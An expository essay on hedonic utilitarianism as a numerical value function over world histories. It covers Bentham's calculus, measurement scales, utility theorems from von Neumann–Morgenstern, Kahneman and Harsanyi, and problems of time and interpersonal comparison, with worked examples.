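# Hedonic utilitarianism as a model of human value: can a value be a number assigned to world states or histories?

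## What does it mean to call a value a function from worlds to numbers?

Hedonic utilitarianism is the ethical theory that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, added up over time and over everyone who feels them. Jeremy Bentham first stated the theory clearly in the eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth. It is the clearest example of a more general idea, that a value can be written as a mathematical function. Such a function takes a description of the world and returns a number.

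A world state is a complete description of how things are at one moment, including who is alive and what each of them feels. A history is a complete sequence of world states from beginning to end. Philosophers often call a history a "possible world". Ben Bramble, in *Welfarism*, defines possible worlds as complete histories of the universe, and he thinks the basic job of a theory of value is to explain what makes some of them better than others. An evaluation function V assigns a real number to each state or history, with higher numbers meaning better. The number assigned to a history h is written V(h).

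People choose acts and governments choose policies, rather than whole histories. A ranking of histories still applies to these choices because, as Bramble points out, we can plausibly settle whether it would be good for something to happen by comparing the world where it happens with the world that would result from the alternative.

The definition of V does not restrict what V measures. One evaluation function counts the kept promises in a history, and another counts the beetles. Calling a value a function describes only its form, which the beetle function shares.

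### The parts of hedonic utilitarianism

John Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the view that one should do whatever will bring about the greatest amount of good. The hedonic version adds an account of what the good is and how to total it. Together these make four claims, and a person can accept some without the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines hedonism about value as the claim that a thing has non-instrumental value if and only if it is an instance of pleasure, and non-instrumental disvalue if and only if it is an instance of pain. "Non-instrumental" means apart from anything the thing causes or prevents. Medicine is good for the health it brings, and health, for the hedonist, is good for the pleasure it brings. "Pleasure" includes much more than sensory pleasure. Chris Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, lists falling in love, solving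 a problem and reading a novel alongside chocolate and sex. He also separates what is good for a person from what makes the world better. The two usually go together, but someone might think that an undeserved benefit improves the life of the person who gets it without improving the world. Hedonic utilitarians hold that every pleasure makes the world better by exactly as much as it benefits the person who has it.

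Next come two claims about adding. The value of a stretch of someone's life is the sum of the pleasure minus the pain in its moments, and the value of a whole history is the sum of those amounts over all the people in it. If uᵢ(t) stands for how pleasant or unpleasant moment t is for person i, with negative numbers for pain, then

V(h) = Σᵢ Σₜ uᵢ(t).

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call the quantity uᵢ(t) instant utility. Time is continuous, so the exact version replaces the sum over t with an integral.

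The last claim, that the right act maximises V, is about what we should do with V and is not part of V. Someone could accept V, agreeing that a history with more pleasure is always better, and still think it wrong to convict an innocent man to bring that history about. Bramble makes the same distinction when he analyses utilitarianism as a theory of value combined with a theory of right action (consequentialism, which judges acts by what they contribute to the value of worlds).

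In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780, published in 1789), Bentham tells legislators how to measure a "lot" of pleasure or pain. For one person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration, certainty or uncertainty, and propinquity, meaning how soon it will come. To judge an act that produces the pleasure, the legislator also considers fecundity, the chance that more pleasures will follow, and purity, the chance that pains will not. When the act affects several people, the legislator also considers extent, the number of people it reaches.

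Only some of these seven dimensions have a place in V(h). Bentham remarks that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act, since the later pleasures and pains will be counted anyway. We can also drop uncertainty and propinquity. Uncertainty matters to somebody who does not know which history will unfold, but within a given history each pleasure either happens or doesn't. Propinquity is measured from the present, and a complete history has no privileged present. That leaves intensity, duration and extent. On Heathwood's similar reading of Bentham, the value of a single pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, once uncertainty and further effects are set aside.

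Bentham then takes one person whom the act affects, adds up the pleasures it produces at first and later, does the same for the pains, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He repeats this for each person affected and adds the results. He did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgment or every vote on a law. He thought of it as a standard to keep in view, and believed a judgment was more exact the closer it came to the full procedure.

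For example, the procedure can be applied to a world that has two people, Ana and Ben, and lasts three days. Each number is one person's pleasure minus pain for one day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Call this history h₁. Its value is V(h₁) = 12 + 9 = 21. In a second history, h₂, Ben's days are the same but Ana's run 6, 4, 2. The total is again 21, so h₁ and h₂ are equally good. Ana's life gets better in h₁ and worse in h₂, but that makes no difference to V, and neither does the fact that Ana has more than Ben.

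### What the numbers have to carry

How much information a number carries depends on its scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which is an ordinal scale, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Talc scores 1 and topaz 8, which means that topaz scratches talc and not the other way round, but not that topaz is eight times as hard. We could replace 1 and 8 with 3 and 500 without losing any information.

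On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences have meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. We may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero, so a plank of two metres is twice as long as a plank of one metre in any unit. The only change we may make is to multiply by a positive constant, as we do when converting inches to centimetres.

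The hedonic sum needs more than ordinal numbers. Suppose Ana had 4 on each of her three days. Her total would be 12, the same as in h₁, so the hedonist would call the two lives equally good. Now square all the numbers, which keeps every moment in the same order. Her days in h₁ become 4, 16 and 36, which sum to 56, while the steady days sum to 48. The uneven life now ranks higher, although the order of the moments hasn't changed.

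An interval scale does better, as long as we compare histories with the same people living for the same time. Adding 5 to every number in the table raises both V(h₁) and V(h₂) by 30, so their ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change when the number of people or days varies. Suppose that in a history h₃ Ben never exists and Ana has 8 on each day, for a total of 24. Then h₃ beats h₁ by 24 to 21. If we add 5 to every number, h₁ wins by 51 to 39, because it has six entries and h₃ has three. So a hedonist who wants to compare all histories needs a real zero, a level of experience that neither adds to a life's value nor subtracts from it. The hedonist also needs one unit for everybody. If a 3 for Ben is not the same amount of pleasure as a 3 for Ana, then 12 + 9 does not measure a total amount of pleasure.

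There is some reason to think the zero exists. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, compare pleasure and pain with felt temperature. Someone who holds one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water will, after a while, report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. Water at different temperatures can therefore produce the same neutral feeling. They argue that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is a natural zero of the same kind, and that it gives some support even to comparisons between people. I think this is good evidence for the zero and weaker evidence for the common unit, since two people can agree on where neutral lies and still differ in how strong their pleasures and pains ever get.

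### Two meanings of "utility"

Writers on this subject usually call the numbers "utilities", a word that has caused much confusion. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, traces how its meaning changed. In ordinary English it means usefulness. Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition, but later economists began to use the word for the good that a thing produces, so that a person's utility came to mean her own good. Economists then added another meaning. In modern economic theory, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, utility is defined by a person's preferences, without reference to pleasure or even to her good. It is the value of a function that represents those preferences, so one thing has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it.

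Kahneman and colleagues named the two main senses of utility. Experienced utility is utility as Bentham meant it, the pleasure and pain that someone feels. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices. To show that the two can differ, they describe a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he does not care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

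The patient in this far-fetched example is not irrational, but his choices are useless as a guide to his pleasure because he lacks a memory. Economists had two reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They thought that nobody can observe or measure it, and that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose what gives them most of it, so their choices will reveal it. The example counters the second reason. Kahneman and colleagues also report cases in which people with normal memories choose the more painful of two episodes, so the gap between choice and pleasure does not depend on brain damage.

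In the story of Ana and Ben, V is a sum of experienced utilities. Inferring it from their choices would require a further argument that they choose what pleases them most.

### Numbers from preferences

Decision utility is attractive because its existence can be proved. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions has a utility function, even if she has never thought in numbers. A result of this type is called a representation theorem.

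They got more than an ordering out of preferences by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example in which you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how much better one is than another, we can offer you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

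This assumes that you judge lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. The theorem replaces that assumption with four axioms about preference:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, you prefer one or you are indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then you like C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in your ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. No outcome is so terrible that you would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its chance.
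4. Independence: if you like B at least as much as A, you still do when each becomes part of a lottery with the same chance of the same third thing, C. What two lotteries have in common should not affect your choice between them.

Many people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so stake their life against ten dollars, even though continuity looks wrong to them when they imagine such a gamble. Philosophers have also disputed the other axioms.

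Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that your preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected u. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), who formalise the proof in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, also state that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient. The outcomes can be anything, including histories, so if your preferences over lotteries between histories obey the axioms, you have an evaluation function for histories.

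The theorem fixes the numbers only up to an interval scale, so multiplying them all by any positive number and adding any constant would serve equally well. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to get 4, which is three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one. The relative sizes of the differences do matter, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility, a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain has utilities of 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella in hand, and 10 for staying dry without one. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, against 5 for taking it, so she should take it. If we change the utilities to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave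 it.

This falls short of what the hedonic sum needs, because it has no real zero and no common unit. You and I might both be indifferent between Bangkok and the same lottery, even though Cardiff would delight me and you would consider it only the best of several bad options.

Ana's utility function u also need not measure how good an outcome is for her. Suppose she always prefers more pleasure to less, but would choose a total of 16 units for sure over a coin toss for 36 or nothing, which gives her 18 on average. These preferences are consistent with the axioms if, for instance, u is the square root of her pleasure, a function that ranks sure amounts of pleasure correctly but does not measure them. The sure 16 then has a utility of 4, while the coin toss has an average utility of 3, the mean of 6 and 0.

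In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is convenient for describing choices under risk, but that nothing in their theorem gives it special ethical standing. Broome agrees. Bernoulli's Hypothesis is his name for the assumption that this kind of utility does measure a person's good, apart from the choice of zero and unit. He thinks it implausible on its face, because it leaves no room for the thought that risk to one's good is itself bad. John Harsanyi, another economist, disagreed with Arrow and held that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their various needs. Broome thinks Harsanyi's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "utility", although he allows that Harsanyi's own work contains a better argument.

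This dispute stems from a difference over whether utilities or preferences are more basic. According to an article on rivals to expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can start with utilities and use them to determine what we should prefer, or start with preferences and derive utilities from them. Hedonic utilitarians start with amounts of pleasure. For them, h₁ and h₂ are equally good because each contains 21 units, and anyone who prefers one to the other for its own sake is mistaken. In the von Neumann and Morgenstern construction, preferences come first and the numbers only represent them.

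### Goodness, valuing and choice

Someone who offers a function V as a model of human value may be making any of three claims. The claim about goodness is that V(h₁) is greater than V(h₂) exactly when h₁ is the better history. The claim about valuing is that V captures what people care about for its own sake. The claim about choice is that people act as if they were maximising V.

Bentham made more than one of these claims at once. On the first page of his book he calls pain and pleasure our "sovereign masters" and says they govern both what we ought to do and what we will do. Later writers separate these claims. Heathwood distinguishes hedonism about value from psychological hedonism, the view that desires for pleasure and aversions to pain ultimately motivate everything we do. Kahneman and colleagues refer to a return to Bentham in their title, but they expressly decline to endorse his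 claim about the sovereign masters. Their theory of total pleasure applies only when someone has already judged, on other grounds, that pleasure is a relevant measure of how good an outcome is.

Each of the three can be true without the others. The man with the toasters cares about not getting hurt, but his choices do not show it. A hedonist about value can accept that most people want friendship and knowledge for their own sake and still think they are wrong about what is good in itself. Different evidence also bears on each of the three. Experiments bear directly on how people choose, and they show that expected utility theory, the standard theory, makes faulty predictions in many real situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these failures do not settle whether people should choose as the theory recommends.

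According to Heathwood, the great historical hedonists other than Sidgwick argued that pleasure is the only good because it is the only thing anyone desires for its own sake. Even if that were true of our desires, the conclusion would follow only with a further premise, that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her. That premise is a rival theory of what is good for people, because it makes desire fundamental and pleasure good only because we happen to want it.

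## How does hedonic utilitarianism get from moments of pleasure to one number?

To calculate V(h) = Σᵢ Σₜ uᵢ(t), as in the table for Ana and Ben, a hedonist has to assign a number to the intensity of each moment, add up each person's moments, and then add the totals of different people. Each step needs its own assumption. For example, someone could accept that Ana's life has a total but deny that we can add it to Ben's.

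### Intensity

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continuously measure the intensity of one person's pleasure. The reading would fluctuate with the passions, hold steady during intellectual work, and stay near zero for hours at a time. A recorder would plot it as a curve over time. The person's happiness during any period would be the area between the curve and the zero line for that period.

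The curve needs a unit for its height. In 1871, an anonymous reviewer of Jevons objected that we can tell that one pleasure is greater than another, but it means nothing in particular to say that eating a beefsteak is to drinking a glass of beer as five to four. Edgeworth quoted this passage, and Skyrms and Narens (2019) quote it again in *Measuring the hedonimeter*. Edgeworth's unit was the just perceivable increment, the smallest rise in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all these increments as equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever feels it.

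In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Tännsjö (1998) describes how to count pleasure in units he calls hedons. Suppose Ana takes a pill for a headache. For each moment after the pill takes effect, we count the just noticeable steps between how she would have felt without it and how she does feel. If there are twelve steps, that moment contributes 12 hedons. If there are several routes between the two states, we use the one with the most steps.

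Derek Parfit and James Griffin both denied that pleasures share a distinctive quality, which may leave nothing to count. Satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy do not seem to share a feeling. Tännsjö replies that each experience has some hedonic tone, and that we become aware of it when our situation changes for better or worse. He suspects that the critics are objecting to the claim that we always know exactly how pleasant an experience is, which a hedonist can give up. His reply is convincing for changes that a person can feel as improvements, but less so for the beefsteak and the beer, where the person may have no view about which was more pleasant and Tännsjö assumes that there is a fact of the matter.

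Treating the steps as equal is also an assumption. Someone may notice a slight easing of agony and a slight easing of mild discomfort, but this does not show that the two changes are the same size. Tännsjö accepts that the choice of unit is a normative stipulation, a decision about what should count.

Counting only noticeable differences creates a further problem. Ana may notice no difference between states A and B, and none between B and C, but still find C worse than A. A would then be exactly as good as B, and B exactly as good as C, but A would be better than C. No assignment of numbers can fit this pattern. In Tännsjö's example, many people enjoy looking at a lawn. Each person who takes a short cut across it gets home sooner and does no noticeable damage, so one more walker always seems to be an improvement. But after the third walker, the lawn looks noticeably worse than it did before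 anyone crossed it. However many walkers we allow, some other number would have been better.

Tännsjö's solution is to count differences too small to notice directly. Ana cannot tell A from B, but she can tell A from C and cannot tell B from C, so A and B must differ. He takes the smallest difference that can be detected in this indirect way as his unit. It may seem odd that a pleasure could increase without anyone noticing, since a pleasure is supposed to be felt. He answers that we do feel each pleasure, but can make mistakes when we compare one with another.

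The new unit leads to what Tännsjö calls the ultra repugnant conclusion. Suppose that torturing one person would take a trillion units from her and give one extra unit, for a moment, to each of a trillion and one people who are already very happy. None of them would notice the gain, but the total would be higher with the torture. Tännsjö accepts this conclusion and blames our reluctance to do so on a failure to imagine very large numbers. His repair makes the arithmetic consistent, but he admits that nobody could show by experiment that a hedonimeter had reached the smallest unit, because a critic could always ask for finer apparatus.

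### Time

Kahneman and colleagues require much less of the hedonimeter. They assume that we can tell which of two moments is more pleasant and can recognise a neutral one. Instant utility then has an ordinal scale with a fixed zero. They ask what else we have to accept to derive a total for a whole episode from a record of instant utility.

They call such a record a utility profile. Two profiles can follow one another to make a longer one, which they call a concatenation. They propose three axioms about the total utility of profiles:

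1. Neutral concatenation: adding a neutral stretch to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Monotonicity in instant utility: raising the instant utility of some moments never lowers the total.
3. Monotonicity in total utility: replacing one part of a profile with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given that the ranking of profiles is complete, transitive and continuous, their Theorem 1 is that the axioms hold if and only if there is a function v such that one profile is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as large a value of

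∫ v(u(t)) dt.

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a nondecreasing function with v(0) = 0, where 0 is the neutral level. The function v converts the hedonimeter's readings into amounts on a ratio scale that we can add.

We can see why the theorem is true by cutting a fixed stretch of time into three or more equal intervals and considering only profiles that stay level within each interval. If two of these profiles share a beginning or an end, monotonicity in total utility implies that the shared part doesn't affect which is better. A 1968 result by the economist W. M. Gorman extends this to any intervals the profiles share. We can then write the ranking as a sum with one function for each interval, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where xⱼ is the level during interval j. Neutral concatenation makes all these functions the same, because an hour at some level followed by a neutral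 hour is as good as the same two hours in reverse order. As the intervals become shorter, the sum approaches an integral.

Skyrms and Narens compare this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An episode that spends two thirds of its time at one intensity and one third at another is like a lottery with those chances, so duration plays the role that probability played in measuring preferences. But an episode with no duration has no value, so the scale has a non-arbitrary zero.

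The theorem guarantees that some function v exists, but many functions meet its conditions. Suppose Ana can have two hours at levels 5 and 5, or two hours at levels 1 and 8. If v leaves the levels as they are, the steady hours total 10 and the uneven hours total 9, so the steady hours are better. If v squares positive levels, the totals are 50 and 65, so the uneven hours are better. Both versions of v satisfy all three axioms, so the axioms don't determine which pair of hours is better.

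We can work out v by comparing intensity with duration. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) gives an example in which an observer judges one minute of pain at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3. For this observer, v(−5) must be twice v(−3). Another observer with the same recording might judge one minute at −5 to be as bad as ten minutes at −3. Both observers satisfy the axioms and read the instrument correctly, but they disagree about how much worse severe pain is than mild pain, which is a disagreement about value as much as about measurement.

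Once we have v, we can compare pleasures with pains. An episode with one hour of pleasure and ten hours of pain is good on balance only if the pleasure averages more than ten times the intensity of the pain on the scale of v. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts feel no regret about their addiction because they judge it by its most intense moments and give too little weight to how long the bad periods last.

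They then add a cardinality axiom, which removes v altogether. Under this axiom, raising the instant utility of two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time does not change which has the higher total utility. Together with neutral concatenation and monotonicity in instant utility, the axiom implies that total utility ranks profiles by the plain integral of instant utility, ∫ u(t) dt (Theorem 2).

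Squaring breaks the new axiom. Suppose two profiles each have an hour at 5 and a neutral hour at 0. If the hour at 5 rises by one unit in one profile, and the neutral hour rises by one unit in the other, the results are 6 and 0 against 5 and 1. Under the axiom these must be equally good, but their squares sum to 36 and 26. To satisfy the axiom, a function must give every one-unit rise the same value, wherever it starts. The axiom therefore justifies the addition that a hedonist wants, but only for someone who already believes, as Edgeworth assumed about his increments, that a rise from 0 to 1 is as large as a rise from 5 to 6.

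Both theorems are about rankings. The cube of Ana's total would rank her possible lives in the same order as the total itself, so a ranking of her lives does not determine which number to add to Ben's. Kahneman and colleagues therefore add an axiom that the total utility of two profiles in sequence is the sum of their separate totals. With this axiom, total utility is the integral itself, up to the choice of unit.

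None of these rankings depends on dates. Kahneman and colleagues set the clock to zero at the start of every profile, so an hour at a given level counts the same whenever it happens. Separability would not be enough to secure this. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Separability*, considers a hedonist whose preferences are separable and also stationary, meaning that if we put the same day in front of two streams of days, her preference between the streams does not change. She may still discount the future. Her value for a stream of daily pleasures p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on is

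v(p₁) + δ·v(p₂) + δ²·v(p₃) + …

where δ is a fixed number. If δ is 1, she counts every day equally. If δ is ½ and v leaves pleasures as they are, then Ana's days of 2, 4 and 6 are worth 5.5, but the same days in reverse are worth 8.5. Neutral concatenation excludes this discounting, because it implies that a pleasure is worth the same with a neutral day before it as with a neutral day after it.

Kahneman and colleagues defend time neutrality by arguing that people choose at a particular moment and give more weight to outcomes close to it, whereas the amount of pleasure in an episode can be measured without taking the viewpoint of any particular moment. Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to weight some times more than others. A man may feel −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and may give the evening extra weight beyond its higher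 score. A hedonist can answer that if his caring makes the evening more pleasant, the 7 should already include that pleasure, and if it doesn't, he cares about something besides pleasure.

It is also unclear whether duration should be measured in clock time or felt time. Edgeworth measured time, like intensity, in just perceivable increments, and Tännsjö concludes that felt time is what matters morally. On this view, an hour that drags in the dentist's chair contains more pain than an hour of equal intensity that passes quickly. A drowning person's last moments, in which her whole life opens up before her, may be worth far more than a few ordinary seconds. Kahneman and colleagues integrate over clock time. To use felt time instead, we would need to measure how long each moment feels as well as how pleasant it is.

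### Does order matter?

Adding up moments can account for the effect that each part of a life has on the others. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a strenuous walk and a book for the afternoon. Her choice will depend on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They agree that the values of events are therefore not separable, but their axioms apply to instant utility, and tiredness from the tennis lowers the instant utility of the walk. If the record of instant utility includes every such effect, the morning has no further bearing on how much the afternoon adds.

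Mitrouchev considers separability perhaps the most problematic part of the theory. In his example, John plays football and then has a beer. His pleasure is 6 during the football, partly because he is looking forward to the beer, and 7 during the beer, which he enjoys as a reward for his effort, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, his pleasure is 5 during the beer and then −3 as he suffers on the pitch, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev asks how the order of the two episodes could not affect John's total.

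The order of the events does affect how much pleasure John gets, but this is not a counterexample to the axiom, because the moments themselves differ between his two afternoons. The beer goes from 7 to 5 and the football from 6 to −3, which is where the effect of order should appear, according to the defence. To refute separability, Mitrouchev would need one afternoon at 6 and then 7, another at 7 and then 6, and a reason to think that one contains more pleasure than the other.

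In a thought experiment that Mitrouchev takes from Kahneman's later work, a man wins two prizes, $500 and $10,000, one after the other, and then suddenly dies. Winning the smaller prize first is better for him, because he would hardly enjoy it after the larger one. But if we know only that he had two pleasures just before he died, one much greater than the other, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care about their order. Mitrouchev replies that the order of the prizes still matters to the man before his death, but his reply is again about prizes, not levels of pleasure.

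Mitrouchev suggests a condition he calls time distance, under which we could reorder two episodes only if they were far enough apart that neither affected the other. The integral does not need this condition, but we need something like it to measure an event once and use the result elsewhere, because we can't use John's 6 for football on a Saturday when he drinks first.

Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, calls the missing property personal independence. An episode has it if it would add the same amount of total utility to any life. Read could not think of any clear example. Even a painful medical procedure leaves memories and changes what someone expects from the next one. He also wants the measurement to be comprehensive, capturing everything relevant in a person's experience at the time. A guest asked how happy she is at a party may report only the happiness the party gives her and leave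 out her worry about a medical test. Read tentatively concludes that we may be able to apply total utility with confidence only to entire lives, and only with measuring techniques we do not have yet.

This criticism weakens the practical use of total utility more than it weakens the theorem. V is defined over whole histories, so a hedonist can accept that football has no fixed value and still hold that every life has a total. But the defence of separability depends on instant utility containing everything relevant, and no existing questionnaire or instrument comes close to recording all of that.

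A harder case is someone who wants her pleasure to be steady. Schwarz doubts that it would be irrational to prefer fairly constant pleasure to wild swings, or the reverse, even for a person who cares only about pleasure. If she would not feel the swings as unpleasant, no change in instant utility can account for her preference, and separability fails. Schwarz suggests that she has an additional basic desire for constancy, which a list of her daily pleasures leaves out. A hedonist can agree that she has this desire and still hold that constancy has no value of its own. But that is a claim about what is good, like the claim that it does not matter whether a life improves or declines, and a more accurate hedonimeter could not establish it.

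### Different people

The theorem about time gives Ana one scale and Ben another. Each scale has a real zero but an arbitrary unit, so we could double all of Ana's numbers without changing Ben's. Skyrms and Narens show that the choice of units can change which option has the higher total. Suppose Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. The options tie at 7. If we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, A wins by 502 to 403. If we multiply Paul's by 100 instead, B wins by 304 to 205, even though neither man's experience has changed.

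They propose multiplying people's totals instead of adding them. B then has the larger product, 12 to 10, and multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 doesn't change the ranking, because the products become 1,200 and 1,000. Multiplying also tends to give more weight to gains for people who have less. If Adam and Eve could have either 5 each, or 1 for him and 20 for her, 5 each has the larger product, 25 to 20, although its sum is smaller.

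This proposal has trouble with pain. When everyone has a negative total, Skyrms and Narens multiply the sizes of the pains and put a minus sign in front. The rule then ranks totals of −1 and −20 (product −20) above −5 and −5 (product −25), so it favors concentrating pain on one person. When some people have net pleasure and others have net pain, they find no sensible rule that is independent of the arbitrary units. The proposal therefore leaves out many histories, including any in which one person suffers for the benefit of others, and the hedonist still needs a common unit.

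Tännsjö gets one number by giving every smallest difference in well-being the same weight, whoever feels it. He also mentions an alternative, treating everyone's worst possible state, or everyone's best, as equal in value. If we fix both ends, the alternative can lead to different decisions. Suppose Ana has 100 smallest steps between her worst and best states, and Ben has 50. A doctor can raise Ana by 30 steps or Ben by 20. She should treat Ana if we count steps, but Ben if we make everyone's range equal, because he would rise by 40 per cent of his range and Ana by only 30 per cent of hers. Tännsjö accepts that his rule gives more weight to people with greater sensibility, and he does not find this objectionable, given that pleasure and pain are what matter.

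Kahneman and colleagues look for evidence that people already share a scale. The relation between the strength of an electric shock and the pain people report is similar from person to person, as is the relation between the concentration of a sugar solution and its pleasantness. In part of their hospital research, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a procedure, and the patients gave no ratings during it. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates predicted the patients' later judgements quite well, with a correlation of 0.71.

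These results show that people use the signs and words for pain in similar ways, and that others can read them. They would be surprising if people's scales were very different. But we would see the same results if all Ben's pains and pleasures were half as strong as Ana's and he still winced, smiled and filled in questionnaires as she does. Mitrouchev reports that Kahneman, in later work, allowed comparisons of size between people who undergo the same thing, such as the same medical procedure. For people who undergo different things, he allowed only comparisons of order. The hedonic sum requires comparisons of size in those cases too, such as between Ana's pleasure in a cup of tea and Ben's toothache.

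### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that arrives at a sum over people without measuring pleasure at all. As Schwarz sets it out, it has three premises, which apply to a fixed group of people:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the same axioms.
3. The Pareto condition holds. If everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good, and if somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better.

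Harsanyi showed that we can then choose utility functions for the individuals and the group so that the group's utility is the sum of the individuals' utilities.

By the Pareto condition, two options that give everyone the same utilities are equally good, so an option's overall utility depends only on the list of personal utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each person the average of her two utilities, and its overall utility must likewise be the average of the two options' overall utilities. A weighted sum of personal utilities always meets this requirement, and no other kind of rule does. We can remove the weights by measuring each person's utility in a suitable unit.

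Skyrms and Narens have an example that shows how multiplication fails. Adam and Eve have these utilities for three options and for a coin toss between A and C:

| | A | B | C | Coin toss, A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Eve | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Product | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 or 9 |

If we multiply first and then average, the coin toss is worth 5. That makes it worse than B even though Adam and Eve are both indifferent between the two, which breaks the Pareto condition. If we average first and then multiply, the coin toss is worth 9 although both its possible results are worth 5, which breaks the independence axiom. Adding instead of multiplying avoids both problems.

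Harsanyi's theorem leaves the common unit of utility undetermined, so it falls short of proving utilitarianism. Schwarz points out that the sum holds only for some choice of units, and that these could make one person's utilities swamp everybody else's. The theorem is consistent with a ranking in which Ana's interests count a thousand times as much as Ben's. To give them equal weight, we still need a way to compare utilities between people.

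Schwarz also thinks that anyone who is not already a utilitarian should probably reject the Pareto condition. If respecting people's rights matters in itself, one option could be better than another even though everyone is indifferent between them. A hedonist rejects this objection because she denies that rights matter in themselves. But she can't accept the condition as it stands either, because it is based on people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer things that give them less pleasure. She has to restate it in terms of what is good for each person, and assume that each person's good also obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

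Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's numbers need not measure anybody's welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection formally in 1991. Ana's utilities, for example, were the square roots of her amounts of pleasure. Suppose Ben's are too, and that we have somehow found a common unit of pleasure and given the two people equal weight. In one history, Ana has 36 units of pleasure and Ben has none. In another, each has 16. The hedonic sum is higher for the first history, 36 to 32. Harsanyi's sum adds the square roots instead of the pleasure itself, so it is higher for the second, 8 to 6.

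One reply is that we have no independent idea of how much welfare a person has. On this view, which Broome explored in *Weighing Goods* (1991), our idea of amounts of good comes partly from weighing possible benefits against each other, and when we do this under uncertainty we use utilities of Harsanyi's kind. It would then make little sense to say that Ana's utility is the square root of some truer quantity.

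This reply may satisfy someone who starts from preferences. It is awkward for a hedonist, who believes that amounts of pleasure exist before anyone gambles with them, and who can use duration to measure them. She could insist that Ana ought to be neutral about risks to her pleasure and always prefer the gamble with the higher average pleasure. Harsanyi's utilities would then match amounts of pleasure. But his theorem doesn't support that claim about risk, and without it the theorem is as compatible with adding the square roots of those amounts as with adding the amounts themselves, which is what Bentham had in mind.

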